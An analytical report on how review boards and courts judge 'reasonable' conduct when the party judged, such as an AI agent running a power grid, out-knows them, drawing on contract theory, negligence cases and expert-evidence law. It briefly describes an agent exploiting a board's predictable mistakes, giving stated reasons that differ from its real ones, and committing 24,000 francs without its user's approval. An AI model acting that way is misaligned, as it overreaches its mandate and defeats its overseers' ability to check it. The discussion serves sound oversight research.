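# Judging reasonable conduct after the fact when the judge is less capable than the party judged

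## Rules, standards and judgment after the fact

Legislators, judges and people who draft contracts often tell others to act "reasonably" without specifying what that requires. Drivers must take reasonable care, and a distributor promises its supplier commercially reasonable efforts. Somebody decides what was reasonable in a given case only after something has gone wrong, by looking back at what the driver or distributor did. Legal theorists call this kind of command a standard, in contrast to a rule, such as a speed limit, whose makers fix its content before anyone acts. The adjudicator is whoever looks back, whether a judge or jury, a regulator, a review board or a human overseer. The reviewed party is the person, firm or AI agent whose conduct is being judged.

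Adjudicators often understand the work less well than the people they judge. For example, juries with no medical training decide whether surgeons were careless. The capability gap is the amount by which the reviewed party exceeds the adjudicator in knowledge, skill or reasoning on the matter judged. How wide this gap can grow before review after the fact stops working is an open question. A jury can hear from other surgeons, but an adjudicator reviewing an AI agent that outperforms every available human may have nobody to consult.

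Suppose an AI agent runs a region's power grid, and its operator has instructed it to take reasonable steps to keep the supply secure. One winter evening the agent cuts off 40,000 homes for an hour, and it later reports that this prevented a blackout across the whole region. A review board must decide whether the cut was reasonable. The board's members know power systems in general, but none of them could have run this grid that evening, and nearly all their evidence comes from the agent: its logs, its forecasts and its simulation of the blackout. The fact that no blackout happened doesn't help them decide, because they would see the same outcome whether the agent was right or there was never any danger.

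### Why the instruction was vague

The operator could have written a better instruction that listed the conditions under which the agent may disconnect homes, how many, and for how long. Economists call the ideal version of such a document a complete contract, which specifies the best action in every circumstance that might arise. Real contracts fall well short of it. *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) sorts the obstacles by when the parties meet them. At the front end, before anything has happened, the parties must foresee the possible circumstances, work out what each party should do in each, bargain, and write the terms. At the back end, they must prove to a court what happened and accept the risk that the court makes mistakes. The uncertainty resolves between the two stages. A grid operator drafting the instruction in spring doesn't know which line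 will fail in January, but the board judging afterward does.

Vague terms make contracts cheaper to negotiate and draft, and commercial parties use them often. Of 24,965 contracts in a database that Scott and Triantis searched, 53% contained the word "reasonable" and 17% the phrase "best efforts".

*Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) gives a reason why the vagueness need not fade as the stakes rise. In its model, a principal (the party giving the instructions) pays for evidence that can distinguish one action from another, and can punish the agent only with evidence that the promised action could not have produced. If distinguishing actions has any cost at the front end, the best contract sorts a continuous range of actions into a finite number of categories and permits many different actions within each. Splitting a category of small width *t* brings a gain on the order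 of *t*³, while the number of pairs of actions that the evidence must newly tell apart grows with *t*². For small enough *t*, the cost of telling them apart exceeds the gain. Back-end costs alone do not have this effect, however large they are. The paper's upper limit on the number of categories also does not depend on the stakes, so a billion-dollar contract can be as coarse as a small one. By the same logic, an operator with a whole region's electricity at risk might sensibly write a loose instruction. However, the model assumes a more favourable position for the principal, who designs the evidence, than in the grid case, where most of the evidence comes from the agent.

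Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this literature to AI. They treat the reward function, the score that a system learns to maximise, as a contract that is bound to be incomplete. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a boat-racing program for points, and it circled the targets collecting points without ever finishing the race. In another, a robot rewarded for moving boxes goes straight through a vase in its path. A human mover on the same terms walks round the vase, because courts and custom supply the missing term and the mover can guess how they would treat breakages. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can make the same guess. One reason they list for leaving gaps on purpose is that the parties expect an adjudicator "with better information in the future" to fill them. The grid board has later information than the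 agent had, but it is far from clear that its information is better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave "for another day" the question of whether robots will need legal institutions of their own to resolve such ambiguities.

### What rules and standards cost

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) is the standard reference on choosing between the two kinds of command. It mostly compares their costs. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone must work out their content in advance. Standards cost more afterwards, because people must predict what the standard will require of them and an adjudicator must then apply it to what they did. The cost of creation is incurred once and the other costs recur, so the choice depends heavily on how often the command will govern conduct.

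Suppose, using invented figures, that a detailed rule on grid disconnections takes $600,000 of engineering studies to write and then costs $2,000 per disconnection to consult and check. An instruction to "take reasonable steps" costs $40,000 to issue, but each disconnection under it costs $6,000 to work out beforehand what the board would accept and $10,000 to review. Over *n* disconnections, the rule costs $600,000 + $2,000*n* and the standard costs $40,000 + $16,000*n*, which are equal at *n* = 40. For five disconnections, the standard costs $120,000 and the rule $610,000; for two hundred, the standard costs $3.24 million and the rule $1 million. Grid emergencies are rare and seldom alike, which is the usual argument for a standard.

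A capability gap can make both reviews and rules more expensive. If the board must hire outside experts and each review costs $30,000 instead of $10,000, the break-even point drops from 40 disconnections to about 16, which favors rules. But the people who would write the rule are no more capable than the people on the board. A good rule for an agent that understands the grid better than they do may cost far more than $600,000, or they may be unable to write one.

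Kaplow also argues that when people can easily find out how a rule applies to what they are about to do, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is decided later. An AI agent may be unusually good at predicting what a board will decide, which should weaken this advantage of rules. That ability is also a concern, because it would let the agent predict the board's mistakes.

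Kaplow's comparison assumes that compliance costs are public knowledge. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) drops that assumption. In its model, the regulated parties act first, and the regulator infers from their actions what care costs them and sets the standard accordingly. The regulator's ability to learn this way is a real advantage of standards, but it comes with two drawbacks. Parties that misjudge the coming requirement must pay to adjust, and a party that is large relative to its market will choose its actions partly to influence the standard. Rules are not open to this kind of influence. An agent that runs an entire grid is about as large as a party can be, and the board may learn what an ordinary disconnection looks like mainly from that agent's own earlier ones.

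### What parties expect of the court

Kaplow treats the cost of applying a standard as a single number, which Scott and Triantis break down. They point out that a court never observes performance directly. Even if a contract calls for a widget exactly 0.0025 inches wide, the judge hears the testimony and cross-examination of an expert who measured it. A vague term adds a step, because a party who promised reasonable care must first persuade the court which activities amount to reasonable care and then prove that it carried them out. Scott and Triantis use "proxies" for observable facts like these that stand in for something the court cannot observe. Parties who specify a ten-pound widget have chosen the proxy themselves, while parties who specify a widget of "merchantable quality" leave the court to decide whether weight matters, and how much.

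Their best illustration is *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corp.* (1978). Falstaff had bought the distribution network of another brewer, Ballantine, and part of the price was a royalty of 50 cents on every barrel sold over six years. Like a tax on sales, the royalty gave Falstaff a reason to sell less beer, so the contract required it to use its "best efforts" to keep volume high. When the seller sued, the judge could not observe Falstaff's effort, so he looked at the sales of Rheingold and Schaefer, two brewers of roughly similar size and location that distributed their own beer and so did not share the revenue. This was sensible, but it was possible only because comparable brewers existed. The grid board would need a comparable operator facing a comparable evening, and choosing a benchmark (the conduct with which to compare the agent's) is hard even when there are candidates.

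The parties are best informed after the event, but by then they are opponents. The choice of proxy therefore falls either to the parties at the time of contracting, when they have private knowledge and a shared interest in a good contract, or to a court later, which has hindsight. A proxy chosen early can stop tracking the market. In *Eastern Air Lines v. Gulf Oil*, the parties had tied the price of jet fuel to a published price for crude oil. Government regulation during the oil crisis of the 1970s then meant that the published price no longer reflected the market, and the court declined to substitute another. A standard would have let the court choose a new proxy. Scott and Triantis themselves say that hindsight helps less when the party has to act before the uncertainty resolves. In that situation, which the grid agent faced, hindsight may even be a liability.

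All this is worth paying for only if the court can tell performance from breach with some accuracy. Scott and Triantis give the example of a widget that is worth $1,000 to the buyer and costs $700 to make with premium veneer, but is worth $600 and costs $500 with ordinary veneer. Premium veneer creates $300 of value and ordinary veneer $100. If the court can tell the two apart without error, a clause requiring premium veneer is worthwhile as long as litigating it costs the parties less than $200 in total. The clause can also work if the court sometimes errs. Suppose damages are $400, and the seller would lose 75% of the time after using ordinary veneer and less than 25% of the time after using premium. The seller still does better to spend the extra $200 and perform. If the court's findings don't depend on what the seller did, the clause gives the seller no reason to perform.

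Parties write "reasonable" into contracts because they expect that, if they litigate, the adjudicator can apply the standard at tolerable cost and with tolerable error. Many contract economists have doubted this. The economist Oliver Hart remarked that his publisher paid him royalties on sales because neither side could have proved to a court whether his book was any good. The legal scholar Alan Schwartz examined litigated "best efforts" clauses and found that courts generally accepted any effort above zero from a distributor. Scott and Triantis cite both and answer that other courts have demanded much more. They add that proof costs less than the theorists suppose, since the parties gather the evidence, a civil court need only find a fact more likely than not, and the truth is usually cheaper to prove than a falsehood.

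Scott and Triantis have the stronger argument for commercial contracts. Experienced firms would be unlikely to keep negotiating over the difference between "best efforts" and "reasonable efforts" if the words had no effect. But the popularity of vague terms is only indirect evidence about courts, because firms settle or renegotiate many disputes, and a clause can be useful even if no judge ever reads it. The evidence also comes from a setting where, as Scott and Triantis assume, the two sides are about equally well informed when they sign, and where each side in court faces an opponent with the means and motive to contradict it. Neither condition holds in the grid case. Schwartz's finding is the greater concern there, because a board that cannot judge the agent's efforts may end up approving whatever the agent did.

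### The steps of a review

"Was it reasonable?" is really several questions, and a capability gap does different damage to each.

1. What happened? The board needs the sequence of readings and commands that evening. The agent may have acted on thousands of measurements within seconds, so the board will read a summary, and somebody or something has to write it.
2. What did the reviewed party know at the time? The logs can show which data reached the agent. They do not show what the agent made of the data. A more capable party may see a warning in figures that look like noise to the board, and it may also claim afterwards to have seen one.
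3. What else could it have done? Perhaps the agent could have bought power from a neighbouring region, disconnected a factory instead of homes, or waited five minutes. The board can test only the alternatives that occur to its members or that the agent chooses to mention.
4. What would a reasonable party have done? If the board compares the agent with a competent human controller, it may condemn a better decision merely because no human would have made it. If it compares the agent with something as capable as the agent, it may be unable to say what that would have done.
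5. What follows? The board might order compensation, restrict the agent's authority or shut it down. The gap matters least here, since people need no special knowledge of power systems to say what an hour without heating is worth. It returns if the board wants to prevent a repetition, because then it has to know why the agent acted as it did.

If the board answered each of the first four questions correctly nine times in ten, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right only about 66% of the time. The errors would probably not be independent, since every answer relies on the same logs and one misleading entry could make several answers wrong. Better logs would help a lot with the first question and somewhat with the second. They would help little with the third, because the actions the agent rejected never took place and left no readings.

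## What reasonable conduct is measured against

An adjudicator needs a benchmark to decide what a reasonable party would have done. Courts have long used three: an imagined person of ordinary prudence, the usual practice of a profession, and the procedure that the party followed before it acted. Imagining an ordinary person in the party's place takes some understanding of the work, asking what the profession usually does takes less, and checking a procedure may take hardly any. But the less a benchmark requires adjudicators to understand the work, the more easily they miss bad conduct.

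### The reasonable person

In the 1830s an English farmer named Menlove stacked hay near the edge of his land. His neighbours repeatedly warned him that it might catch fire, but he disagreed. The stack later caught fire and burned buildings nearby. His lawyers argued that he had honestly followed his best judgment, but in *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837) the court held him to the caution of a person of ordinary prudence. Law teachers commonly present the case as the first appearance of the modern reasonable person, as Hurwitz and Lu note in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (2026). The capability gap was the reverse of the one this report considers, because Menlove understood hay less well than the people around him. Jurors from a farming county could also easily imagine themselves in his place.

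According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), judges apply the benchmark by putting themselves in the position of the person whose conduct is in dispute and asking what they would have done instead. Even between people of equal ability, this goes wrong in a predictable way, because adjudicators tend to imagine themselves rather than a reasonable person. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) collects the criticism. Some legal scholars complain that the reasonable person looks suspiciously like the judge. The psychologists Simpson, Alicke and colleagues found in 2020 that people judging someone else's harmful act relied more on what they would have done themselves than on the standard of a reasonably prudent person. A juror with no surgical training cannot fix this by trying harder, because imagining herself in the operating theatre doesn't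 tell her what a competent surgeon would have done.

Judge Learned Hand offered a more arithmetical version in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability *P* of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss *L*, or *B* < *PL*. In the grid agent's case, suppose an hour without power costs each household $20, so that disconnecting 40,000 homes for an hour costs $800,000. If a regional blackout would cost $200 million, and nothing cheaper would have prevented it, the disconnection was justified whenever the chance of a blackout exceeded 1 in 250. The board can estimate both costs without knowing much about power systems, but it cannot estimate *P*, which decides the case. Very few people could tell from that evening's readings whether the risk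 was 1 in 100, which would justify the disconnection, or 1 in 1,000, which would not. The agent's own forecast may be the only estimate available.

When people judge negligence, they tend to give more weight to whether conduct was common than to whether its benefits exceeded its costs. Arbel reran the experiment that found this, along with two others on lay judgment, using language models in place of the human subjects. Across nearly 10,000 simulated decisions in the three experiments, the models showed the same pattern on negligence. A lay board would probably begin by asking what other grid operators do.

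### Professional custom

English courts made accepted practice the test for doctors in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam had fractured his hips during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor gave without using a relaxant drug or having anyone hold him down. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in the field accepts as proper, even if other doctors would do something else. The jury found for the hospital. American malpractice law also compares a doctor with members of the profession in good standing.

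Under *Bolam*, an adjudicator only has to find out from expert witnesses whether respectable doctors do without relaxant drugs, not decide whether the drugs are a good idea. This makes the task much easier for someone who cannot follow the medicine. The drawback is that the profession sets its own test.

The House of Lords limited this in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), holding that a court need not accept a body of professional opinion that has no logical basis. The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, suffered brain damage after his breathing failed in hospital. A doctor had not come when a nurse called her, and the case depended on whether, if she had come, she could properly have decided not to put a tube into his airway. The experts disagreed. The trial judge admitted that, as a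 layman, he found the argument for the tube appealing, but he refused to replace the experts' view with his own. The Lords upheld his decision and said they expected judges to reject expert opinion as illogical only rarely.

American courts claim a broader power over other trades, and the standard authority is *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats. In March 1928 the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, towards New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and two barges sank off the New Jersey coast. The trial judge found the tugs unseaworthy because they had no radio receivers, with which they would have heard a weather warning in time to take shelter. Hand upheld the finding even though tug owners had no general custom of fitting radios. He wrote that common prudence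 is usually reasonable prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts make the final decision on what care requires.

Hand could reject an industry's usual practice because he understood what a radio was for. According to the summary of his opinion on Casebriefs, a website for law students, a suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable, and tugs could receive weather forecasts twice a day. Anyone can see why a captain towing half a mile of coal barges would want to hear them. The trial judge in *Bolitho*, by contrast, faced a medical choice and did not trust his own reaction to it. In practice, judges can call a whole trade careless mostly when it neglects precautions whose value an outsider can understand, and there are fewer such precautions when the capability gap is wider.

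Customs also get their value from what a trade has learned from its accidents over many years, and AI developers have not had that long. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed American technology cases and found that courts almost never treat compliance with an industry standard as conclusive proof of care. They think customs around AI may deserve even less weight than usual. Some customs also develop to satisfy courts. American courts began admitting X-ray pictures as evidence in 1897, and surgeons were soon advised to take X-rays in difficult cases, even if chiefly for their own protection. That habit was probably good for patients too, but other customs formed this way may not be.

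AI developers also don't form a profession in the way doctors do. Hurwitz and Lu point out that the professional standard mostly applies to licensed occupations that discipline their own members, and computer science is not one of them. An AI agent running a power grid is in much the same position as the manufacturers' representatives they describe, who advise surgeons on medical devices in the operating theatre. The representatives are not doctors, so the professional standard fits them badly. But they are there because they know the device better than the surgeon does, so it is hard to justify a lesser standard that leaves a jury to work out the technicalities alone.

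### The procedure and the reasons given

Judges who feel unable to assess a decision often assess how the party reached it instead. Under the business judgment rule in American company law, courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and believed that they were serving the company. A shareholder who cannot rebut the presumption normally loses, however badly the decision turned out. In *Joy v. North* (1982), Judge Ralph Winter explained that lawsuits are a poor way to evaluate business decisions because the circumstances are hard to reconstruct in a courtroom years later. His other reason, that shareholders accept the risk of bad decisions voluntarily and can spread it over many companies, does not apply to the people in the 40,000 homes.

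Courts can still hold directors liable for how they made a decision. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the board of Trans Union had agreed to sell the company for $55 a share when the shares were trading at about $38. But the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent because they had approved the sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, without a valuation and without reading the agreement. The judges could reach this finding without knowing what Trans Union was worth. Boards responded by routinely buying a bank's opinion that the price was fair, though it is debatable how much this improved their decisions.

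In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by five votes to four, an Environmental Protection Agency order to reduce lead in petrol. The health evidence was suggestive but incomplete, and two of the judges disagreed about how closely courts should review such evidence. David Bazelon wanted judges to keep away from the technical merits. He called review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" "dangerously unreliable", and thought courts should insist on a procedure that exposed the agency's reasoning to scientists and the public. Harold Leventhal replied that Congress had given agencies wide powers on the understanding that courts would check how they used them. He agreed that judges should show restraint, but thought they had to acquire whatever technical background a case required.

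Bazelon's approach moves the technical judgment from the judge to others. It works if outside scientists read the record, understand it and have some way to object. Leventhal's approach works if a judge can learn enough in the time available, as a diligent judge probably could with the lead studies of the 1970s. Either condition could fail when the party under review is more capable than both the scientists and the judges. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court limited Bazelon's approach for a different reason, holding that courts generally may not make agencies adopt procedures beyond those the law already requires.

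American administrative law also restricts which reasons count, because courts judge an agency's order by the reasons the agency gave when it made the order. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had prevented a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought during its reorganisation, citing court decisions about the duties of people in positions of trust. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the order, and it refused to uphold the order on a different ground. The commission then reached the same result, this time citing its own experience with reorganisations, and won when the case returned to the Court in 1947. An agency can therefore make the same decision again for better reasons, but its lawyers cannot defend the original order in court with reasons the agency did not give.

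A rule like this would suit the grid board. The operator could require the agent to record its reasons before each disconnection, and the board could ignore anything the agent added later. The agent could not then fit its account to the outcome. It could still write its original reasons with the board in mind, and an AI's stated reasons might not be its real ones. Negligence law has no such restriction, so a surgeon may defend an operation with reasons that first occurred to an expert witness.

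In 2025 the Supreme Court strongly endorsed deference to agencies in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal board that approved the railway had written an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court faulted the report for neglecting the effects of extra drilling and refining. The justices reversed that ruling without dissent. In the majority opinion, Brett Kavanaugh wrote that courts should defer to an agency's choices about the depth and breadth of such a report as long as they fall within a broad zone of reasonableness. The statute here only requires agencies to study environmental effects, so the decision does not settle how courts should treat every kind of technical judgment.

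A 3,600-page report is some evidence of care, if only because specialists had to spend a long time writing it. But an AI agent could produce a report that long for every disconnection within minutes, whether or not it had been careful.

### Measuring AI agents against people

Reed and colleagues doubt that judges can extend their usual method to AI, because a judge cannot imagine being an AI system. Where people agree on how to measure performance, as with reading medical scans, regulators could set the human score as the minimum and raise that minimum as systems improve. Most work has no agreed measure, and people assess one another by peer review. For that work, Reed and colleagues suggest that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation.

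This standard is practical because human professionals can testify about it, the public already tolerates that level of risk, and firms are used to answering for what their employees do wrong. Reed and colleagues propose it as workable for now, but they allow exceptions. For example, society might accept a diagnostic system that is slightly worse than a specialist if specialists are scarce and the system is much faster.

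Parliament has already adopted something similar for self-driving vehicles. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a demanding standard because real traffic includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car could be safer than average and still fall well short of it. Officials consider this level of safety when they approve vehicles for the road, but it doesn't give a court a way to judge whether a car was right to swerve in a particular incident.

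The human-level benchmark works well for some failures on the grid. Suppose the agent disconnected a district with a hospital in it when disconnecting an industrial estate would have worked just as well. Any experienced controller would have avoided that, and the board can call one to testify to that.

Now suppose the agent could have cut off 2,000 homes instead of 40,000 by rerouting power in a way too intricate for any human controller to work out, but it did not look for a better plan. A competent human would also have cut off 40,000, so the board clears the agent, although 38,000 homes lost their heating needlessly. The more capable the agent, the more avoidable harm the benchmark permits. The board wouldn't know the harm was avoidable unless somebody showed it the rerouting plan.

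*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, under which courts take account of any skill or knowledge a person has beyond what most people have, and so expect more of that person. A mountain guide cannot excuse a mistake on a glacier by showing that a tourist would have made it too, and a court can ask other guides what a guide could have done. The same principle would remove the agent's leeway, but only if the adjudicator knew what the agent's extra ability made possible.

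Some decisions have no human counterpart. If the grid was going to fail within two seconds, a human controller would have done nothing, because nobody can read the instruments and act that fast. Compared with doing nothing, almost any action by the agent looks good, including cutting off ten times as many homes as necessary. Long before AI, grid engineers dealt with this problem by using relays that automatically disconnect customers when the frequency of the supply falls below a preset level. In August 2019 such relays cut off about a million customers in Britain, and investigators could compare what the relays did with what engineers had set them to do. They could not make that comparison for an agent that works out its own response during the emergency, because nobody set the response in advance.

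The human benchmark may also become harder to apply as agents take over the work. It depends on people who still do the job and can say what a competent person would have done. If agents run the grid for twenty years, most of those people will have retired.

Kolt (2026) warns in *Superintelligence and Law* that even if lawyers manage to translate human standards for AI, agents could comply with all of them and still do great harm. Billions of agents might rapidly make small decisions that are individually harmless but destructive in total, and a board that reviewed one decision at a time would approve them all. On the other hand, Kolt notes that courts have dealt for centuries with corporations and governments, which also exceed the abilities of any individual, and have had to ask what a "reasonable corporation" would do. Kolt calls the law's record there mixed, which may be generous. Even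 that record may overstate how well courts would handle AI, since a court that cannot understand a corporation can at least question its employees.

### Judging the design, or counting the accidents

Some scholars would spare the adjudicator from judging the agent's decision at all. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for the companies that build agents. One of Yao's examples is a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship that he could not afford. Yao would not have a court ask whether the agent negotiated reasonably. The court would look for four features in the design:

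- The agent describes any high-risk action and waits for confirmation before taking it.
- It shows users how certain it is and where its information comes from.
- It checks from time to time that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
- The company keeps tamper-evident records of what the agent did.

Yao argues that judges and juries can establish whether these features exist without any expertise in machine learning.

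This is again a review of procedure, applied to the agent's designer, and it can detect and miss much the same things as the review in *Van Gorkom*. It is convincing in the Davos case, where anyone can see that a spending limit or a request for confirmation would have prevented the loss. In the grid case, an agent with all four features could still cut off 40,000 homes for no good reason. A confirmation step also helps little when the person confirming has seconds to answer and understands the situation less well than the agent.

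A second difficulty is that Yao asks for "proportionate" checks at "foreseeable" moments of high risk. Both words are themselves standards, so a court will need some of the expertise that the checklist was supposed to make unnecessary. Reed and colleagues similarly complain that under the EU's AI Act, officials can easily verify that a company completed the required steps, but whether those steps make anyone safer depends on how well the regulator predicted which ones would be needed.

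Mukherjee and Chang also look at design, and treat a system's safety features as a proxy for the care its makers took. They extend *The T. J. Hooper* by arguing that a developer who ignored a prediction of the harm in the system's own logs is in a weaker position than the tug owners, who had merely failed to obtain the means of knowing. An adjudicator can use this argument without matching the system's abilities, because the warning is already in the logs. The argument doesn't help when the agent failed to foresee the harm or left no record of foreseeing it.

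In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) would instead compare accident rates, and treat an algorithm as negligent if it causes injury more often than the combined average for all humans and AIs that do the same thing. Diamantis pools the two groups because he thinks a human benchmark sets the bar too low for many tasks, and many fields have too few algorithms to compare with one another.

Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers cover 900 million miles and have 1,800 accidents, while AI drivers cover 100 million miles and have 50. The combined rate is 1.85 accidents per million miles, so an AI system with a rate of 1 per million meets the standard. If AI drivers later cover 900 million miles and humans 100 million, with each group's accident rate unchanged, the combined rate drops to 0.65 and the same system is negligent. The standard becomes stricter as AI improves and spreads, and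 the adjudicator needs only to count accidents and miles to apply it.

This answers the capability gap where accidents are frequent and obvious, but grid disconnections are rare and mistakes in them are hard to see. Suppose competent controllers disconnect homes unnecessarily one time in ten. An agent no better than they are would still get through ten disconnections without a mistake about 35% of the time, so a clean record over ten is weak evidence that it is better. That chance falls below 5% only at 29 disconnections, and a grid might not need that many in a decade. To count mistakes, the board would also have to recognise them, which it cannot do from the outcome alone.

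### Other AI systems as the peer group

If no human is a suitable comparison, another AI system might be. The board could give five other systems the readings the agent had when it acted and ask each what it would have done. This has an advantage over a panel of surgeons, because the board can hide the outcome from the systems and repeat the exercise as often as it likes.

But the five systems' answers may not be independent. Kolt expects agents to be built on a handful of base models, the general-purpose models that companies adapt for particular jobs, so one model's quirks can turn up in agents that seem unrelated. Reed and colleagues warn that agents trained on overlapping data may converge on the same strategy without colluding. If each of the five systems is wrong one time in ten and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. That rises to 10% if the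 systems share a flaw and always err together, and the board then sees all five systems agree on every wrong answer.

Common practice among AI systems may also fall short of reasonable care. If every system learned from the records of cautious human operators, they may all disconnect homes too readily, and the agent under review would be following the custom of its trade. The board would then have to judge the custom itself, as Hand did, but without a missing precaution as simple as a radio to point to.

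Such a peer group could also be hard on people. Kolt imagines AI systems one day drafting laws with standards of care so high that no human could meet them. The human controllers of a neighbouring grid could face a similar standard if boards came to treat the agents' performance as ordinary care.

Finding peers is hardest for the agents that need review most. If the agent is the best system available, every comparison system is weaker, and the board cannot easily tell whether a system that disagrees has found an error or missed something. If a stronger system exists, the board can use it more directly, by asking it to look for a better plan. Suppose it finds the rerouting that would have cut off only 2,000 homes. The board could never have devised that plan, but it may well be able to test it in a standard simulation of the grid and so learn that the agent could have done better, which a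 human benchmark would not reveal. The board would have to limit the second system to the data and the few seconds that the agent had. Otherwise, a strong enough system could probably improve on almost any decision, and the board would condemn nearly everything it reviewed.

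## How courts decide between technical experts

If the board cannot tell whether the grid was about to fail, it can call engineers who say they can. Courts routinely do this in cases about surgery, burst tyres and toxic chemicals. This becomes difficult when two well-qualified witnesses contradict each other, because an adjudicator who needed experts to answer the question probably cannot tell which of them is right.

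Learned Hand made this objection in 1901, when he was a 29-year-old lawyer, three decades before the tugboat case. He asked in the *Harvard Law Review* how jurors could choose between opinions "founded upon an experience foreign to their own", when "it is just because they are incompetent for such a task" that anyone calls an expert. Lawyers still quote the passage. Bracewell's *'Williams' Tackles 'Frye' and Scientific Evidence*, a law firm's commentary, opens with it and then discusses *People v. Williams* (2020), a New York case about an unconventional DNA test.

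Medieval English courts sometimes let people with the relevant knowledge decide a case by choosing jurors from the trade in question. Cooks and fishmongers, for example, tried a fourteenth-century Londoner for selling bad food. Judges could also ask skilled people for advice, which they were free to ignore. Later, each side began hiring its own expert to testify before a jury that knew nothing about the subject. Hand wanted a neutral panel to advise the jury instead. Ten years later, as a federal judge in a patent case, he complained that courts continued to "blunder along without the aid of unpartisan and authoritative scientific assistance". *Expertise on Trial* (Dillon, 2018) opens with that complaint and finds lawyers still making it a century later.

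Jurors who cannot follow the science might try to judge the scientists' honesty instead. Saks (2023) calls this "more of an illusion than a solution". Cross-examination sometimes catches a liar, but jurors see far fewer signs that a sincere expert is wrong.

### Screening the witnesses

Through the nineteenth century, American judges let almost any qualified expert testify and relied on cross-examination to test the testimony. *Frye v. United States* (1923) was an early attempt at a stricter rule. James Frye, on trial for murder, wanted the jury to hear the result of a lie-detector test based on blood pressure. The appeals court in Washington excluded it because the technique had not gained general acceptance among scientists in the field. Under *Frye*, a judge can rule on a technique without knowing whether it works, by asking whether the field accepts it. The judge still has to decide who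 belongs to the field, and Dillon notes that a narrow definition tends to favour the side offering the evidence. Polygraph examiners, for instance, think better of lie detectors than academic psychologists do.

The Supreme Court replaced this test in the federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the families of two children blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for the children's birth defects. Under *Daubert*, judges decide for themselves whether an expert's method is reliable. The Court suggested that they consider whether a test could show the theory to be wrong, how often the method errs, whether other scientists reviewed the work before publication, and whether the field accepts it. Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected that this would turn judges into "amateur scientists".

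In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may examine an expert's conclusions as well as the method, and may exclude an opinion that goes too far beyond the data. Joiner, an electrician who smoked and had a family history of lung cancer, blamed his own cancer on PCBs, chemicals found in the transformers he worked on. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after large doses. The Court also held that appeal courts should overturn rulings on expert evidence only for abuse of discretion, so two trial judges can reach opposite conclusions about the same studies and both rulings can stand.

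In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), an expert had concluded, largely by looking at and feeling a burst tyre, that a defect had caused the blowout. The Court extended *Daubert* to engineers and all other experts. It told judges to apply the criteria flexibly and to check that a witness is as rigorous in court as specialists in the field are in their ordinary work, which again makes professional custom a standard, this time for judging the witness.

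Many judges still admitted doubtful expert testimony and left the jury to decide how much weight to give it. In 2023 the rule-makers responded by amending Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that courts had been treating the conditions for admitting an expert as questions of weight. The rule now states that the side offering the expert must convince the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets those conditions, which include sufficient data, a reliable method and a reliable application of that method to the case. In principle, a judge who cannot tell whether a method is reliable should now exclude the testimony.

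It is unclear whether the earlier changes had much lasting effect on which experts juries heard. Dillon describes a RAND study of 399 rulings in civil cases between 1980 and 1999, which found that judges excluded more expert evidence for about four years after *Daubert* and then began to exclude less. Most other studies found little long-term difference. But lawyers challenged experts more often, so *Daubert* at least led people to ask about reliability.

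### Whether judges can apply the criteria

The psychologist Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges for *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001). They asked whether each *Daubert* criterion was useful and how the judge would apply it, then used the answers to rate the judge's understanding. Although 88% of the judges called falsifiability useful, only 6% clearly understood it and 35% clearly did not. One said, "I would want to know if the evidence was falsified." Similarly, 91% called error rates useful, but only 4% clearly understood the criterion. The judges could ask the interviewer to define any criterion, but only one of the 400 did so for error rates.

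The scoring behind these figures was a little harsher than it looks. Vague answers did not count as clear understanding, and most answers on error rates were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The survey is also 25 years old. The judges did far better on the other two criteria, with 71% clearly understanding peer review and 82% general acceptance. A judge can apply these two criteria by finding out what scientists think, without understanding the science.

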